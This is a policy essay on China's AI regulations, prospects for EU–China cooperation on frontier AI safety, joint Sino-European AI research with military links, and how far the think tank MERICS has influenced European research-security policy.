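Two months after Arcesati's study, China's internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see in video apps, news apps and search engines. Rules on deepfakes and generative AI followed. China regulates one application at a time, while the EU has a single broad law. ISDP (2026), a Swedish think tank, calls China's approach "vertical governance".

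The draft algorithm rules mixed user protection with political control. They required companies to explain their algorithms and remedy any harm they did to users' rights, but also to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable content. The final rules include a filing requirement and also try to stop platforms from misusing algorithms to schedule gig workers' shifts.

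The 2022 deepfake rules require clear labels on synthetic material. The 2023 generative AI measures cover algorithms, content and data together. According to ISDP, these measures aim to ensure that training data is "true and accurate" and to introduce licences for AI models.

On its AI overview page, MERICS treats the three as steps towards one system, which its analysts call "a de-facto licensing regime" for public chatbots. They link the draft generative AI measures to the CAC's interest in controlling online content. They concluded from the first approvals, in August 2023, that censorship was "not an insurmountable obstacle" to releasing a chatbot. Each comment is only a sentence or two long, and none covers how well companies comply.

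The rules the CAC proposed in December 2025 go beyond political content. If a chatbot user talks about self-harm or violence, a human operator would have to step in, and the company would have to notify the user's guardian if the user is a child. Companion services would also have to let users leave a conversation as soon as they ask, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). European regulators worry about the same harms. But a company can only detect talk of self-harm or violence by monitoring conversations, and it could use much the same tools to look for political dissent.

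### Reasons to take the rules seriously

There is a case for studying China's AI rules even if one does not trust its government. Sheehan (2022), of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* that dismissing the rules as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses, though tempting, would mean missing some of the world's largest regulatory experiments. Europeans had long debated whether people should have a right to an explanation when an algorithm affects them, and China's rules were about to test whether companies could provide one.

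Sheehan also identified the government body behind each approach. The CAC wrote binding rules and had the most power. A think tank under the industry ministry was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI". The Ministry of Science and Technology took the lightest approach, relying on ethical guidelines and asking companies to supervise themselves.

Arcesati, who hoped for common ground, had noted that the science ministry's principles closely resembled EU guidelines. If Sheehan was right about the balance of power, the part of Chinese policy most like Europe's had the least force.

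In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues write that China mainly wants to foster innovation, with a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU wants ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights. They nonetheless think each could learn from the other. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) reports that both sides' official principles endorse fairness, privacy, safety and transparency but prescribe different methods.

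Chinese legal scholars are also working on questions that Europe has not settled. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum compared three academic drafts of a general AI law. One would fine companies at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against employees who report safety concerns, and would protect a wider range of reports than the EU AI Act. Beijing may never adopt these drafts, but a scholar's 2019 draft of the personal data law had some similarities to the law China passed in 2021. The AI drafts are therefore worth reading as early signs of what a Chinese AI law might contain.

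The Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank that describes itself as non-governmental, makes a different case in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), an EU-funded collection. CCG accepts that an opaque recommendation algorithm can raise real security concerns, but objects that governments single out TikTok for its nationality when American platforms are just as opaque. It proposes independent audits that test what an algorithm does without exposing its source code, and "trusted data corridors" between countries whose protections are equivalent in effect, even if their laws differ.

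Audits of this kind would also be useful to Europe. But CCG applies its principle of equal treatment only to other governments, which weakens its argument. It does not discuss China's restrictions on foreign chatbots and platforms, which would violate that principle. Nor does it say how Europeans could verify equivalent protection in a country whose police can use personal data almost without limit.

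### Cooperation on frontier AI

Arcesati's essay on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in di Carlo's collection is more open to cooperation than her 2021 study, but only on a narrow set of topics. She considered major agreements between the EU and China unachievable and examined each risk separately to find where cooperation was still possible.

Cybercrime offered little basis for cooperation, since China is a major source of cyberattacks on Europe and hackers based there have tried to exploit American AI models. Influence operations offered little either. She saw more room for talks on keeping AI from helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear or biological weapons, which even rival governments want to prevent. Neither side was prepared for a loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. European law concentrated on applications and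 on enforcement after the fact, and Chinese safety research had not yet led to binding standards.

She also thought the Chinese leadership was beginning to worry about more than content. A non-binding framework from September 2025 covers risks ranging from unemployment to losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But Beijing is keen to spread AI through the economy, which could make it more willing to accept risks.

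Arcesati proposed that European governments openly back informal talks between scientists and other experts. She suggested topics that need not reveal sensitive technology, such as emergency preparedness, frameworks for testing models and funding for safety research. She also proposed that regulators learn more about Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 had serious security flaws but was too small to count as a "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. She thought ignorance about China had turned Europe's justified rejection of surveillance into a barrier to almost any contact.

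Even safety testing is risky, because a government can learn from it how to improve its own systems or attack those of others. In 2021 Arcesati described BAAI as a hub for international work on AI ethics. By 2025 the US had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it. She warned that the listing could discourage Europeans from working with BAAI.

Arcesati's June 2026 contribution to ChinaFile shows how quickly this problem has grown. It discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had given only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Chinese officials had asked for access without success, and the EU's cyber agency had been invited only the week before. Such a model can find software flaws for defenders to repair or attackers to exploit, and Arcesati reported that the Chinese security company 360 was working on both uses. She called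 on Beijing and Washington to find some common ground, and noted that Xi and Trump had agreed in May to resume talks on AI. The EU and China were both short of access to the most advanced security tools, but she did not suggest that they respond together.

### Separating safety from censorship and surveillance

Negotiators have sometimes separated shared aims from party politics. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, wanted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to include "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI. Zhu traces the idea to traditional Chinese philosophy, while Arcesati considered the official language of harmony part of a project to keep the party in power. Some delegates rejected the wording, so the drafters wrote of "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead and kept related ideas about coexistence. All 193 member states adopted the text.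 The compromise was fairly easy because the recommendation is not binding.

The institutions are harder to separate. The CAC, which oversees censorship, also announced the 2025 safety framework, and chatbots must satisfy the agency on content before they can reach the public. European experts who help the CAC test models for dangerous knowledge would be helping the same agency that decides what chatbots may say about politics. The "trustworthy AI" certificates that Sheehan described raise a similar problem. The first batch, in November 2021, went to facial recognition systems. A certificate may show that such a system is reliable, but the police can still use it to track people.

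Chinese authorities clearly can enforce rules against companies. Regulators intervened against ZAO, cities have fined companies over data privacy, and the CAC reviews chatbots before their release. It is much less clear whether users receive the explanations they are due under the algorithm rules. None of Arcesati's examples shows a regulator or court restraining the police. As of December 2025, only voluntary standards covered the frontier risks on which Europe most wants cooperation.

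Topics such as car safety, emergency contacts and keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists look like reasonable places to start cooperating, because Europe would benefit even if China's domestic controls stayed the same. Joint testing of models is riskier and would need stronger evidence. The most useful evidence would be Chinese regulators holding back a politically harmless model because it failed a safety test, and publishing the reason.

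## Research ties with China and MERICS's effect on European policy

European and Chinese researchers were writing thousands of AI papers together each year while governments weighed whether to test AI models with Chinese institutions. Arcesati and colleagues counted these papers in *AI Entanglements*, which MERICS published in November 2023. It contains the institute's most detailed data on Europe's AI ties with China, as well as specific advice to governments, so it is a good test of whether MERICS has affected policy.

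### How closely Europe and China work together

The study covers 36,951 joint Chinese-European AI papers from 2017 to 2022, with Europe defined as the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. About 47 percent of the papers had British partners and 12 percent had German ones. Joint papers grew from about 5 percent of Europe's AI papers in 2017 to about 10 percent in 2021. Their share of China's English-language AI papers rose only from 6 to 8 percent, because China's total output was growing so fast.

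The imbalance is greatest for Britain. In 2021, 21 percent of British AI papers had a co-author at a Chinese institution, while about 3 percent of China's English-language AI papers had British partners. Arcesati and colleagues took this as a sign that Britain may be coming to depend on Chinese researchers.

Because the study counts only papers in English, it makes Europe look more important to China than it is. Arcesati and colleagues found very few joint papers in China's largest database of scientific literature, so including it would have greatly increased China's total but added little to the number of joint papers. ReConnect China's *Report on the results of the research cluster on EU-China research cooperation*, from an EU-funded project, covers the joint patents that the study left out.

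The authors also compared their main database with Scopus, another database of scientific papers, and found that its results for Sweden and China were usually within 5 percent of those from Scopus.

Most of the ties began with individual researchers rather than agreements between universities, so a ministry that reviewed only formal partnerships would miss most of the collaboration. Of the 527 German institutions with any joint papers, 370 had fewer than ten, while the Technical University of Munich had 1,348.

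The authors also report that China funded 80 percent of the papers that named a funder, but the chart behind this figure counts each funding source separately, so a paper that lists five Chinese programmes counts five times. The figure shows that Chinese funding is common, but not what share of the papers it supported. In Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses* (2023), Arcesati said that the collaboration seemed to come more from Chinese than from European initiative, which could influence what researchers study. One research manager had observed that Chinese partners typically wanted knowledge, while the Europeans were more interested in the money.

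Investment ties were much smaller. From 2017 to 2022, investors based in China or Hong Kong took part in 98 of 8,037 deals in European AI companies, or 1.2 percent. This is a minimum, because some Chinese-controlled funds have their headquarters elsewhere. European investors took part in 81 of 2,165 deals in Chinese AI companies, or 3.7 percent. The Chinese companies raised about 11.2 billion euros in these deals and the European companies 1.4 billion, but both totals include money from other investors, so they don't show how much moved between Europe and China.

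### Papers with military and police links

Arcesati and colleagues counted 16,386 joint papers with a co-author at a Chinese institution controlled by the military or closely tied to it. They call this roughly half of all the joint papers, but it is 44 percent. The counts for the 36 institutions in their table add up to only about 14,000, even with a paper counted once for each partner, so the published figures don't fully explain the total. Most of these papers involved the "Seven Sons of National Defense", nominally civilian universities that supply the armed forces with research and staff. Only 87 list the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, as a partner.

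These figures show who took part but not what they studied, and many of the papers were about medicine or the environment. Arcesati and colleagues therefore searched for papers on topics such as target tracking and biometric surveillance, and published 34 examples in an annex. In one, from 2017, researchers at Cranfield University in Britain and the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, wrote about missile guidance. In another, from 2022, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a PLA university on identifying buildings in satellite images, which could help with automated targeting.

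Other examples are harder to judge. One paper, by researchers in Leiden and at a Chinese military university, is about transferring fashion styles between pictures of people. The study includes it because similar techniques could help produce fake images for propaganda. The 34 papers show that some European universities were not checking their partners carefully, but the study does not estimate how many of the 16,386 papers were harmful.

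### Recalibrating ties or restricting them

Despite these findings, Arcesati and colleagues advised Europe to judge the risks of research ties case by case instead of cutting China off. They argued that Europe could prevent all leakage to the Chinese military only by ending collaboration altogether, and that even then Chinese researchers could read most European results once published. Europe would also lose useful work on drug discovery, early signs of cancer and energy use in 5G networks. Banning whole subfields would not work well either, since the same computer vision methods can identify cancerous cells or the faces of an ethnic minority.

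They also pointed out that other researchers cited European-Chinese papers more often than European ones. This is weaker support than it looks, because international papers tend to get more citations anyway.

They advised governments to consider closing certain AI subjects to students from universities linked to the Chinese military, police or intelligence services, but to avoid blanket bans on institutions that do a lot of civilian research. Governments could do both only if they kept the list of subjects short, because so many Chinese universities have military links. Arcesati acknowledged to Science|Business that screening could lead to discrimination by nationality or ethnicity, but thought it necessary because "otherwise we won't have the defences to protect our research base".

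There is a good case for stricter rules. EU export controls exempt basic research and, in AI, mostly cover hardware. One university compliance officer told Arcesati and colleagues that scientists there routinely worked with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services on "clearly dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military uses. Most of it was not basic research.

In the 2026 MERICS comment *Europe's research dilemma*, Junusova and Hmaidi added that more Chinese institutions were hiding their military affiliations. They wrote that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or state security, so checking the institution alone cannot separate safe projects from dangerous ones. They asked whether Europe should accept joint research even on climate if it improves China's military capabilities. Like the 2023 study, the comment recommended looking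 at each project, but it put much more weight on the risks.

The European Commission argues for openness in its *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026). Research security means managing the risks of international research, such as knowledge reaching foreign militaries or helping governments violate human rights. The Commission says that science advances fastest when the best researchers can work together, and that contact keeps diplomatic channels open. It prefers rules that apply to every country, because singling out one or two could stigmatise researchers from those countries and cause officials to overlook threats from elsewhere.

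Safe collaboration depends largely on whether universities can recognise a dangerous project. Arcesati and colleagues describe two scientists who each dropped a collaboration after taking security advice. iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that makes monitoring tools for the police, had contacted one of them, and the other was about to invite a researcher who worked on killer drones. These cases suggest that advice can work, but the risks in both were fairly easy to find. If partners conceal their links, universities will need help from intelligence services or will have to turn down more projects than they would like.

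### Funding, hearings and citations

MERICS has received public money, spoken at hearings and appeared in official documents, but a think tank can do all three without changing any policy. Little of the evidence for these activities concerns AI research.

Public funding is the easiest to establish. The Foreign Office supported *AI Entanglements*, and a 2025 document from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lists MERICS's China technology radar among government-supported projects to build expertise on China. MERICS also helped Copenhagen Business School lead "Dealing with a Resurgent China", a project with nine partners, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Upgrading independent Knowledge in China*. Science|Business reported that the EU gave the project 4 million euros. The project included MERICS's *Europe-China Resilience Audit*, which compares how vulnerable 11 European countries are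 to China. These grants show that governments wanted to know more about China, but not that they acted on what they learned.

Politicians have also asked MERICS for its views. Shi-Kupfer's *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Menschenrechte und humanitäre Hilfe des Deutschen Bundestags* (2020) is a written statement on digital surveillance for the Bundestag's human rights committee. The programme for a European Parliament hearing in November 2025, *China's influence in the EU and globally* (European Parliament, 2025), listed Jacob Gunter, who heads the institute's work on the economy and industry. MERICS also invited policymakers to a closed meeting in Berlin to discuss the findings of Arcesati and colleagues. Politicians also consulted other institutes. In 2021, the European Parliament's special committee on AI commissioned the European Council on Foreign Relations to study the technology's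 geopolitical effects, according to Agence Europe's *European Council on Foreign Relations warns of geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence*.

Citations of MERICS are scarcer. Members of the Bundestag linked to a MERICS comment on China's five-year plan in a question to the government, but they used it to support a point about industrial policy. The European Commission says it drew on think tank reports for its *Proposal for a Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024), but it doesn't name any. The chapter on threats in the Commission's 2025 monitor cites a study by the Global Public Policy Institute, another Berlin think tank, and recommends a list of public sources that doesn't include MERICS. Officials often use work they don't cite, so this does not rule out influence, but there is little evidence of it.

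### Who acted first

Some EU decisions that might be credited to MERICS publications came before them. The EU called China a systemic rival in March 2019, a month before MERICS published *China's Digital Rise*. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months before the institute's study of Chinese AI ethics. In October 2023, a month before *AI Entanglements*, the Commission listed AI among the critical technologies whose risks member states should assess. These publications could not have prompted the decisions, though earlier work or private conversations could still have played a part. The Commission's list instead influenced *AI Entanglements*, in which Arcesati and colleagues advised member states to start from it.

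Research security is a more plausible example of MERICS's influence. On 6 December 2023, three weeks after *AI Entanglements* came out, the Commission opened a public call for evidence. It presented its proposal on 24 January 2024, and national governments adopted it as the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024). This non-binding text has much in common with MERICS's advice. It encourages countries to set up advisory services for researchers, and universities to check their foreign partners and disclose who funds their research.

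Officials had been working on these ideas since before then, though. The European Commission traces the proposal to a strategy of May 2021 and had promised new research security measures in June 2023. The Dutch government opened an advice centre for researchers in 2022, and Arcesati and colleagues cited Dutch and British advisory services as examples. The EU and MERICS may well have drawn on the same sources.

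The Council wanted policies that treat all countries alike, whereas Arcesati and colleagues wanted governments to help universities investigate particular Chinese institutions. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Council also asked the Commission for some country-specific tools, and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs noted that commentators saw China as the proposal's main target.

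German guidance on AI research with Chinese partners, *Hinweise zu wissenschaftlichen Kooperationen im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz mit chinesischen Partnern*, is closest in subject to *AI Entanglements*. The guidance calls for a fundamentally different approach to such cooperation because the government sees China as increasingly a competitor and rival, and it refers to the national China Strategy of 2023. That strategy came out before *AI Entanglements*, so it could explain the guidance without any influence from MERICS.

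The toughest measure came in February 2026, when the EU tightened the rules for Chinese organisations in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. According to The Next Web (2026), Chinese organisations can still join projects, typically with their own money, but Wessling and Bartsch (2026) write in *Fragmented Europe* that the rules effectively exclude them from some key areas. The Chinese government had been paying for Chinese partners in EU projects since 2015, as Arcesati and colleagues noted, so exclusion would end projects that a loss of EU money would barely affect.

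If the EU is excluding Chinese partners from whole areas of technology, it has gone further than MERICS advised in 2023. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, reports that the programme for 2023 and 2024 already restricted Chinese participation in some sensitive fields, so the restrictions began before the MERICS study appeared. In *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology*, Arcesati (2026) says the EU institutions are leading Europe's change of approach, while member states are divided over how urgent the problem is and what they are willing to pay.

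### Criticism, sanctions and government money

When Beijing sanctioned MERICS in March 2021, it accused the institute of spreading lies. MERICS denied this, but both the accusation and the denial were too general to help in judging its AI research. Beijing cannot have been responding to the ethics study or *AI Entanglements*, because both came out after the sanctions.

The sanctions suggest that Beijing considered MERICS prominent enough to punish, but they are weak evidence that it affected legislation, because they were retaliation against the EU and also hit individual scholars. The sanctions did not permanently cut MERICS off from Chinese institutions. By December 2025 it belonged to the core group of an EU-funded dialogue between think tanks, alongside the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institute of International Studies, according to the European Policy Centre (2025).

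A more useful objection to the security-minded approach comes from Germany, where Wessling and Bartsch report that many in science and business consider not working with China a risk in itself. MERICS accepted much of this argument in 2023, when Arcesati and colleagues warned of the downsides of cutting ties. Junusova and Hmaidi were less sympathetic three years later. They warned that Europe's traditional openness increasingly threatened its strategic interests, and accepted that closer scrutiny would be an unwelcome expense for universities.

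German government funding is also poor evidence of MERICS's influence on policy. The research ministry funded the project behind Junusova and Hmaidi's comment, but they wrote that Germany had "done little" to implement the EU's research security recommendations, while the Netherlands had set up a national contact point. Germany has issued guidance on AI research, but its ministries have been more willing to fund the institute's advice than to follow it.
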